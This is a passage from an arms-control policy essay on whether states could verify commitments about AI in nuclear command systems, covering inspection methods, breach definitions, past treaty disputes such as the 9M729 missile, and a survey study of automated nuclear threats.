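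The necessary scope of an inspection is also unclear. Fujimoto and Benz report that integrating nuclear command is one of five main lines of work in the Pentagon's plan to link all its forces in one command network. An inspector who wanted to know whether AI had influenced a nuclear warning might therefore have to examine the conventional network too.

Finally, inspectors may miss what a state does not declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material is not going into weapons, originally concentrated on facilities that states had declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under that arrangement, and Baker finds that the inspections were not enough to detect them. The agency later gained wider powers in many countries, but it still relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspect sites. At those sites,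 inspectors can swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material, whereas a deleted computer program may leave no trace, or only traces that the owner can explain away.

### What evidence each commitment would need

The three main kinds of commitment would require different evidence.

| Commitment | What an outsider would have to establish | What the check would expose | How the owner could hide a violation |
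|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on any launch | Every route to the launch network passes through a person who can refuse | Connections into the launch network | Build a second route |
| A kind of AI is excluded | No covered system contains or uses it | The software in every covered system | Remove it before the visit, or run it elsewhere |
| The risk stays below a number | Every route to an accident, and how often each safeguard fails | Most of the system, including its weakest points | Leave out a route, or change an estimate |

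To check the first commitment, an inspector needs to know only whether a warning program's output can reach the weapons without a person's action, not how the program recognises a missile. Demonstrating on one console that a person must act would be fairly easy, but proving that no other route to the weapons exists would be very hard.

If a state automated its ordinary launch procedure, the crews it replaced would know and could reveal it, and their training would change or stop. Baker lists whistleblowers, spies and careless accomplices among the sources that can reveal secret violations. Such sources would be less likely to expose an automatic fallback, which a small team could build and which would sit unused until a war.

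Verifying a ban on a kind of AI requires a wider search than verifying a technology-neutral commitment. An inspector with full access to a computer could often recognise a large neural network by its parameter file, without learning what the network does. A small network would be easier to miss. The owner could also run the model in another building and send only its answers to the warning centre, so the inspector would have to trace the source of each important piece of data.

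Verifying a numerical limit requires the most disclosure, because the assessment behind it covers the whole system. An enemy could use the assessment to choose which safeguard to attack first, and even a rival that read all of it would have to accept some estimates that nobody can confirm.

A state could also easily conceal a violation in its figures, for instance by assuming that operators have independent sensor readings when they see only the AI's output. A rival could detect this only by learning what the operators see on their screens and how they behave in tests.

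This counts against Saltini and Pan's claim that broad safety goals are "far more practical" than rules, which they call exceedingly difficult to verify. They do not explain how one government would check whether another had met its safety goal. Their general goal of no increase in risk may be even harder to check than the number, since a rival would also have to examine the baseline. Goals may still be more practical because they suit different designs and future technology, but that does not make them easier to verify.

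Rules are not always easier to check than goals. How much of the command system a commitment covers seems to matter more. The narrow rule on launch decisions concerns only a few connections, but General Assembly resolution 80/23 calls for human control and oversight of the whole command system, and checking that would require access to most of it. A rule that leaders must have enough time and independent evidence would also require broad access, because inspectors would have to learn how fast warnings arrive and what leaders see. A limit on how many false attack reports leave a warning centre each year is a goal, but checking it would require records from only one place.

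### Ways to check without exposing secrets

Governments could verify compliance through several methods that reveal less than an open inspection. All of these methods exist in some form elsewhere, but no rival governments are known to have used them to check AI in nuclear command.

| Method | What exists now | What NC3 would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Partial statements by several nuclear-armed states | Details of where people decide and where AI is used |
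| Exchange of assessment methods | Joint guidance by civil nuclear regulators in three allied countries | An exchange between rivals |
| Joint tests on stand-in systems | Unclassified wargames and experiments | An imitation system that rivals design and test together |
| Reviewed safety arguments | Civil safety regulation | A reviewer whom both sides trust |
| Tamper-evident records | Common tools in civilian computing | Proof that the records describe the real system |
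| Pass-or-fail checks | Radiation checks on missiles | A reliable equivalent for complex software |

Publishing doctrine is the easiest step. A government could state who may order a launch, which functions it will never give to software, and what a person must do before an order goes out. It would choose the wording, so it would not have to reveal anything sensitive. The government could lie, but foreign intelligence services and its own officials would have a definite statement to compare with what they observed.

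Governments could then exchange their methods for assessing their systems while keeping the results secret. Each would explain what kinds of fault its analysts look for and how they treat a single fault that disables several safeguards. Some of these details could reveal a state's concerns. For example, a long chapter on forged satellite data might suggest that the state was worried about its satellites. A government could also share methods that its engineers don't use.

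Joint tests would show whether the methods work. Two governments could build an unclassified imitation of a warning centre, using invented radar data and a commercial AI model. A third party would plant faults in it without telling either side. A team from each government would look for the faults and estimate how often the imitation would produce a false attack report. The teams would then compare their answers with each other and with the results of a long simulation. If one team estimated one false report in 1,000 runs and the other estimated one in 100,000, the two governments would have little reason to trust a shared numerical limit.

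In such a test, a state would mainly reveal how skilled its analysts are, and it could hide this by sending weak ones. The result would also provide no direct evidence about the real warning centre. But the tests would give engineers from both countries practice in examining AI together, and they could make their mistakes on a system that no country uses for defence.

Reviewers could learn more about the real system from a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. The state would start with a claim, such as "no single false input can cause a launch order", and divide it into smaller claims, such as that the warning software has no connection to the launch network, that the leader sees two independent sources, and that officers have practised rejecting false reports. The state would attach evidence to each smaller claim, and reviewers would look for unsupported claims and dangers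 the argument omits.

Reviewers need the evidence as well as the argument, so this method could reveal wiring diagrams, test results and training records. An international body that held such material for several nuclear-armed states would be a prime target for spies. As a compromise, cleared national reviewers could examine the evidence, while the international body saw only the argument and the reviewers' signed conclusions. Other governments would then have to trust those reviewers. A state could also cheat by writing a convincing argument about a system that differed from the one it used.

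Tamper-evident records address the narrower problem that a state could later alter its software or logs. They rely on a mathematical function that turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different fingerprint, and if the function is well designed, nobody can practically reconstruct a complex file from its fingerprint. A state could therefore give a rival the fingerprint of its launch-control program while keeping the program secret.

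The same idea works for a log. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would alter every fingerprint after it. If the state gave its rival the latest fingerprint every month, the rival could tell if earlier entries had been rewritten. After a dangerous incident, the state might agree to open a few entries, for instance to show that an officer had rejected an AI warning. The rival could confirm that these were the entries from that time.

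The fingerprints would reveal almost nothing, except that a new one would show the state had updated a program. Most cheating would happen before the record was made. An officer could enter false information, or the state could leave a second system out of the log. A fingerprint also can't show that the computer is running the file, only that the file is unchanged. CNAS mentions continuous software monitoring and building functions into hardware, but only as possible future solutions to this problem. The method would probably suit launch-control software, which should change rarely, better than an AI model that engineers often retrain.

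A pass-or-fail check would resemble the New START radiation check, which inspectors used to settle a question about an object without learning its design. For software, both sides might examine an empty computer and seal it. The owner would then load the secret program, the computer would run an agreed set of tests, and a green or red light would show whether the program passed. Afterwards the owner would erase the memory.

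The rival would worry that a computer built by the owner might always show a green light, and the owner would worry that one built by the rival might secretly record the program. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with their own equipment and, according to Baker, use tamper-indicating devices, data authentication and calibration tests. The equivalent of a calibration test would be to load a program that both sides know should fail and check that the light turns red.

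Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true, for example that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret information behind it. Such proofs exist, but applying them to a large AI model is demanding, and CNAS says future progress might allow private verification of military software. Like the sealed computer, a proof would apply to the program that the owner submitted, but could not show that the same program was running in a bunker.

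Even yes-or-no answers can reveal sensitive information if a rival chooses the questions. Suppose a warning program reports a missile when a signal exceeds a brightness threshold, which could be any of 1,000 values. By asking whether the program reacts at a chosen brightness, a rival could halve the possibilities each time and find the threshold in ten questions. Negotiators would therefore have to fix the test cases in advance and limit how often anyone could repeat them.

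CNAS also suggests restricting physical features that others can observe, since software can be hidden. For example, states could ban all small armed drones, because autonomous ones are hard to tell from the rest. For nuclear launch, states could agree to put a hand-operated switch with no electronic bypass between an order and the weapons. They could show one another a sample of the switch, much as New START allowed each side to show the features of a new missile. A rival still could not rule out a hidden bypass, but it could ask about a specific object, and engineers can examine a switch much more completely than a neural network.

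### What Baker's study offers

Mauricio Baker of Stanford University reviewed how verification worked in three groups of treaties: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian forces, and those banning nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure. This record is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted serious cheating under these systems. Under the three American–Russian treaties with extensive inspections, Baker counts only one allegation of a serious secret violation. The United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect. Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about violations that stayed secret.

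His lessons for AI concern training models on very large numbers of specialised chips. He considers a system in which mechanisms on the chips help to show whether a developer has followed the rules, and identifies secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents as the main obstacles. He concludes that preparation could reduce all three to a level that governments managed in nuclear arms control. This would include developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' data, and setting up a limited early system that governments could later expand. He estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as civil nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

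Little of the work on monitoring large training runs applies directly to AI in nuclear command. A large data centre holds thousands of chips and is hard to hide, whereas a finished warning program might run on a few ordinary computers. Even a perfect record of large training runs would not show whether someone had copied a model into a command centre. Such a record might be somewhat more useful for the largest language models, which need many chips to train. But companies already train these models for civilian customers, so inspectors could know that a model existed without knowing whether a President's advisers were using it.

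Baker's point about starting with a limited system transfers better. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. In the first arms-control agreements of 1972, the two superpowers relied on satellites and other intelligence because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would be spies. They later accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and then of the more important long-range ones. Gottemoeller recalls that during the first START inspections, in March 1995, American inspectors often stood knee-deep in snow through three- or four-hour discussions of procedure. Relations were formal and sometimes adversarial at first, but improved over the years.

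For AI, a similar start might be a joint test on a mock warning centre, followed by checks on real software that predicts when missile parts will fail. That software is less sensitive than launch systems, and a mistake in it is less likely to start a war. But successful checks would not guarantee access to launch systems. The Soviet Union, for example, let inspectors count its missiles but did not open its command system to them.

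### When states might keep a promise they cannot fully check

Scharre and Lamberth identify verification as one of several conditions for arms control. States must first want the restraint, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against the harm or instability it causes. The restraint must also be feasible, which requires clear limits and that states can comply and verify that others do. An agreement is easier if it needs only a few states.

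A ban on machine launch decisions does well on most of these conditions. Few governments want machines to make that decision, the main restriction is easy to explain, a state can comply by keeping a person in charge, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. However, the ban fails on verification. A ban on AI in early warning would do worse, because several governments expect military benefits from using AI there and disagree about what counts as AI. A government might not know whether its own system complied with a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, even though such a limit looks clear on paper.

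Scharre and Lamberth also show that some agreements have restrained states without formal inspections, including the 1925 ban on using poison gas and the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. This restraint depended on states being able to observe one another's conduct in some way and fearing that an enemy would respond in kind. These cases give only limited support to an unverified promise about AI, because soldiers notice when an enemy uses gas, but restrictions on AI in nuclear command "would likely not be observable by an adversary".

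A government might decide not to automate its launch decisions for fear that its rival would do the same. But it might also automate them because it wrongly suspected that its rival already had, and the rival could not easily prove otherwise. Published doctrine and contacts between engineers could reduce such suspicions, though they would not be enough to verify compliance with a treaty.

Fujimoto and Benz think the time for AI arms control may not have come, and see voluntary transparency measures as another tool. They want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing verification with arms-control specialists, because neither group has the tools yet. Working together makes sense because arms-control specialists know how to confirm a fact about a weapon without exposing its design, and AI researchers are more likely to see how a developer could disguise a model or prepare it for a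 test. The two groups could do much of this work on stand-in systems without a treaty. To check a real launch system, they would need access from a government, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have offered it.

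## What would count as a breach and who would judge it

Inspectors with full access to a launch system could still disagree with its owner about whether the system breached an agreement. With missiles, a breach is usually easy to define. Under New START, for example, deploying a 701st missile or bomber was a breach. But a numerical safety goal limits the chance of an event that has never happened, and a state can exceed that limit without any visible change.

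### What a quiet year or an accident would prove

Ten years without an accident would be little evidence that a state was meeting Saltini and Pan's illustrative limit, a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of an accident each year. Suppose a rival is 99 per cent sure that the state is exactly at the limit, but sees a 1 per cent chance that the true risk is 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times too high. Even at that higher risk, the state would have a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding an accident in any given year. After ten years without one, the rival should still put the chance of a breach at 0.99 per cent, down from 1 per cent.

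An accident would be much stronger evidence of a breach, though not proof. It is 10,000 times as likely with the dangerous system, so the rival should then put the chance of a breach at about 99 per cent. That figure depends on how likely the rival thought a breach was before the accident. A government that had put the chance at one in a million would raise it to only about 1 per cent. The owner could also blame an intruder, and the evidence would arrive only after a nuclear launch.

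States could instead limit something frequent enough to count, such as false attack reports from a warning centre. Chance would still affect the verdict. Suppose the limit is an average of two reports a year, the reports occur at random, and the text treats five or more in one year as a breach. A state that averaged two would still have a 5 per cent chance of being judged in breach in any year. If all nine nuclear-armed states averaged two, there would be a 39 per cent chance each year that at least one was wrongly judged in breach. A state that averaged four, twice the limit, would stay below the five-report threshold in 63 per cent of years.

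Counting over five years is better. If 16 or more reports in five years counted as a breach, the chance of a wrongful accusation would still be about 5 per cent, but a state with twice the permitted rate would avoid being found in breach only 16 per cent of the time. However, the state might well have replaced the software before anyone reached a verdict.

### Three duties compared

Lawyers distinguish duties of result, which require an outcome, from duties of conduct, which require a certain kind of effort. A limit on accidental launch is a duty of result. States could also promise to carry out an agreed assessment, which is a duty of conduct, or to correct any fault they find, which has elements of both.

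| Duty | What would breach it | What a judge would need to know | How a state could comply and stay dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the risk below a limit | A true risk above the limit | The whole system and every estimate in the calculation | It could not, if the limit is low enough, but nobody could confirm that it complied |
| Carry out an agreed assessment | A missed date, a missing step or assessors who run the system | When the assessment took place, what it covered and who did it | Ignore the findings |
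| Correct known faults | A recorded fault still there after the deadline | The list of faults and the repairs | Avoid looking for faults |

A duty of result can also treat governments unfairly. A government that analysed its system carefully but misjudged a failure rate could be in breach, while one that did no analysis would comply if its system happened to be safe.

The duty to carry out an assessment is the easiest to judge. If the agreed method includes a search for faults that could defeat several safeguards at once, a state that skips the search is in breach, whether or not such a fault exists. The method has to be specific, unlike the duty in the 1971 US–Soviet agreement.

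A duty to correct faults would give the assessment a consequence, but on its own it would reward governments for not looking for faults, so drafters should combine it with the duty to assess. Assessors would enter each fault in a dated record, and the government would have, say, 60 days to repair it or disconnect the software. The text would also have to define a fault, because engineers cannot fix every serious hazard. For example, a leader may have only two minutes to decide because two countries are close together. One solution would be to apply the deadline only to faults for which the assessors can name a remedy, and to require a written explanation for the rest.

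Neither duty guarantees a particular level of safety. A state could assess its system thoroughly, repair every fault it found and still run a risk above the limit. But other governments would have a better chance of establishing whether it had done what it promised.

### Who could judge

Under the US–Russian nuclear treaties, each government analysed the evidence and decided for itself whether the other was complying, with no outside body to judge (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*). Joint commissions let the two sides exchange facts and work out compromises, but could not enforce them. If this process failed, either side could withdraw.

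A state that judged its own nuclear command system would have the best information but also the strongest interest in finding no breach. It could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the decision to a legislative committee or an inspector outside the military, though rivals might not trust them either.

A bilateral commission would need an agreed set of facts, such as which version of a program was running, what it did and whether officers could overrule it. An outside body would need little more than dates, a list of topics and the assessors' qualifications to judge whether a state had carried out a required assessment. It would need far more access to judge whether the state had complied with a numerical limit.

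The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which ended well, shows how much the wording of a rule matters to a judge. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required large early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over its territory. In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction in Siberia, far from the edge of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States took the matter to the treaty's commission in 1983, and three members of Congress visited the site in 1987. The members largely agreed that the radar would be useless for guiding a missile defence, but its position and direction still broke the rule.

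In September 1989 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. The facts were clear by then, but he also had political reasons. American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not accept a new treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood. Stefanovich (2020), in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, adds that Moscow wanted to keep the United States in the missile-defence treaty and had its own complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

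A prescriptive rule on location made the breach easy to establish, even though the radar posed little danger. Under a goal such as "do not contribute to a nationwide defence", the Soviet Union would have had a much better case. Similarly, an investigator can establish that an AI program is connected to a launch network, but both sides could argue for years about how much danger the connection creates.

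Governments can also choose not to find a breach. In 2007 Russia tested a version of its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The START treaty then in force banned adding warheads to an existing type and required a new type to differ substantially from the old one. Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have counted as a violation, arguably a militarily significant one. But Washington did not want a dispute, so the treaty's commission agreed that the launchers would carry distinctive markings and the new missile's container would have a red-painted box on the front. If two governments wanted to avoid a dispute over AI, a commission could find a similar solution, whether or not it improved safety.

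### The dispute over the 9M729 missile

The longest-running recent dispute was over whether Russia's 9M729 ground-launched cruise missile could fly more than 500 kilometres and therefore violated the INF Treaty. The chronology below draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile in secret, according to US intelligence |
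| 2008 | US officials notice activity that concerns them |
| 2013 | Washington raises the matter with Moscow |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia but does not name the missile |
| November 2016 | The treaty's commission meets for the first time since 2003 |
| Late 2017 | Washington names the missile, and the commission meets again |
| November 2018 | US intelligence publicly explains how it thinks Russia broke the treaty |
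| January 2019 | Last talks fail, and Russia displays the missile's container |
| 2 February 2019 | Both countries suspend the treaty, and Washington gives notice of withdrawal |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

The American case that Russia had violated the INF Treaty depended on combining two sets of tests. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains that the treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either set of tests might not have looked like a breach on its own, but together they produced a banned weapon.

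Russia apparently replied that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. It denied having a new missile of the kind Washington described until Washington published the name. It then said the 9M729 was an upgrade of a permitted missile and had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. Officials said it was longer than the earlier model because it had a larger warhead and guidance system.

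The two governments also disagreed about whether Russia had seen the evidence. The State Department said it had given Moscow the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies that built the missile. Podvig and Woolf report that Washington never released its evidence that the two missiles were identical, but did share it with some NATO allies. Coats thought Russia kept asking for more evidence so it could learn how the United States had detected the tests. Stefanovich gives the Russian view that nobody produced solid evidence even in private, and notes that intelligence can be mistaken or political. Both complaints are reasonable, since an accuser may have to reveal a valuable source to prove its case, and the accused cannot answer evidence it has not seen.

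Russia had complaints too. It had objected to American target missiles since 1999, to armed drones since the early 2000s, and later to land-based launchers in Romania that it believed could fire cruise missiles. Soon after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of that type, which supports the last complaint.

Either government could call a meeting of the commission at any time to "resolve questions relating to compliance" (Reif, 2016, *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*). But the commission did not meet for 13 years, and inspections had ended in 2001. In January 2019 Russia offered to demonstrate that the 9M729 could not fly beyond the limit if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. Washington rejected the offer and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers.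 American officials also stayed away from the display, because observers cannot tell how far a missile flies by looking at a container on the ground.

Physical evidence reached the public only after the treaty had ended. The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, a Reuters report from 2026, describes photographs of debris that outside experts said very probably came from the 9M729. Ukrainian prosecutors said one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025. The prosecutors represent a country at war with Russia, and Russia could have upgraded the missile since 2019. Even so, the range they reported is hard to reconcile with the maximum Moscow claimed.

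That dispute lasted six years from the first American complaint to the end of the treaty, even though satellites could watch the missile and engineers could measure its range. A dispute over warning software would probably be harder to settle. The owner could say that the accuser had seen only a test version, then delete that version. The accuser might have learned of the program from a spy or by breaking into the network, and could not admit either without losing access and alarming the owner about the safety of its nuclear command.

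An agreement on AI could avoid some of the procedural failures. It could require the commission to meet twice a year without waiting for a request, require an accuser to name the system and the clause at the start, and set a deadline for the accused to reply. These rules would not force a government to admit a breach, but the two sides would discuss specific facts sooner.

### When the system changes after the agreement

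An assessment applies to the system as it was at the time. A model update can change which false signals look convincing. A new data source can improve the average result while making two safeguards depend on the same satellite. The risk can also change if officers start to use an advisory program as a filter, even if the code stays the same.

Drafters therefore need a list of events that trigger a new assessment. It could include:

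- a new or retrained model
- the addition or loss of a data source
- a change in what the software may do, or in who may overrule it
- a false attack report that gets past the first human check
- the passing of a fixed period, such as two years, without any of these

A size threshold would spare governments from repeating the assessment after every small repair, but it creates a loophole. If only updates that raise the rate of false reports by more than 20 per cent trigger an assessment, five successive updates that each raise it by 15 per cent would double the rate without triggering one. The 9M729 tests raised a similar problem, since permitted steps added up to a prohibited result. The threshold should therefore apply to the total change since the last version that assessors fully examined.

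Crises need a different rule, because a government on high alert will not stop for a month of analysis. It should assess its crisis settings in peacetime, including who receives the power to launch and which checks officers may skip. Switching to a setting that nobody had assessed would then be a breach. Governments would probably want an exception for attacks that destroy part of the system, with a strict duty to assess the improvised arrangement afterwards.

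Reporting each trigger as it occurred would reveal information about a state's systems. A rival notified of three reassessments in a month might infer that a warning system was having problems. States could reveal less by reporting only once a year how many triggers had occurred and whether they had completed each assessment.

### Why a government might want to look dangerous

These duties assume that governments want fewer accidents. A government that hopes to frighten its opponent may benefit from appearing to have given up control. A nuclear-armed country may not believe the threat of a nuclear strike, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can prevent a crash by swerving.

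A computer that launches automatically could serve the same purpose, since it would follow its program even if that meant national suicide. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such a threat would work. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

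The researchers recruited 800 members of the British public in September 2023 and assigned each to one version. In February 2024 they repeated the test on about 1,060 people, leaving out the sentences that stressed whether Putin or a computer had the final say. In October 2024 they gave the milder wording to 117 members of parliament (MPs), each of whom saw both versions in random order. The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated. The small differences shown for MPs are from an earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

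| Question | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Slightly lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Chance that Russia uses one by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

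In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. But 42 to 47 per cent supported defying the automated threat, so automation did not come close to ending resistance. Automation also did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed or increase support for military spending, so the threatening state avoided some of the drawbacks the researchers had expected.

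The MPs' responses are harder to interpret. Automation made them less willing to defy Putin, but it did not make them think a nuclear strike more likely (they put the chance at about 39 per cent in both cases). That does not fit the theory that automation makes the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or that they thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The study did not test either explanation. A difference of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is also only about ten people, and answering a survey is very different from voting during an invasion.

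The scenario also removed the hardest step for a real government, proving that the system exists and is switched on. A bluff might work, and the researchers note that a state could deliberately leave this ambiguous. Unlike Perimeter, which Schwartz and Horowitz call defensive, an automated threat in support of an invasion would use fear of a launch to stop others from helping the victim.

A safety goal that only sets a numerical limit could permit automatic launch. If states instead promised that only a person may decide to launch, a leader who announced an automatic launch system would openly break that promise, and other states would not need an inspector to prove it. To cover bluffs and deliberate ambiguity, the commitment could also forbid states to threaten automatic nuclear use, whether or not the system exists.

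### What could hold states to the commitment

Reciprocity helped to support missile treaties, because a state that exceeded a limit could expect its rival to build more missiles too. Podvig and Woolf consider the ability to respond to a breach essential to a stable agreement. But responding in kind works poorly for safety commitments. If Russia made its warning system more prone to false alarms, the United States would gain nothing by doing the same, and both countries would be in greater danger. A government could instead withhold something else its rival wanted, as Washington did over the Krasnoyarsk radar. This works only if the rival still wants something, such as another treaty.

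The damage to a state's reputation depends on whether others can see the breach. Five years of public accusation did not make Russia give up the 9M729, although NATO governments supported the American finding. A dispute over a calculation would probably embarrass a government less than a dispute over a missile. Missing a published date for an assessment would be more visible, and the government's own legislature could ask why.

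Self-interest is the most dependable of the three, because it does not require a rival to detect anything. A country that launches by mistake can expect retaliation, and its leaders would be among the likely victims. But governments had this reason for caution before any agreement, and they have still accepted risks in return for faster retaliation. They may also underestimate those risks, or give too little weight to the harm an accident would do to other countries.

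An agreed assessment could help officials who underestimate the danger by showing them weaknesses they had not known about. It would do much less to restrain a leader who understood the danger and wanted to use it as a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the benefits of such a threat would come during the crisis, while drawbacks such as a rival's larger military budget would take years to appear. A state is therefore most likely to abandon the commitment when it expects a quick gain, and the other parties should decide in peacetime what they would withhold in response.
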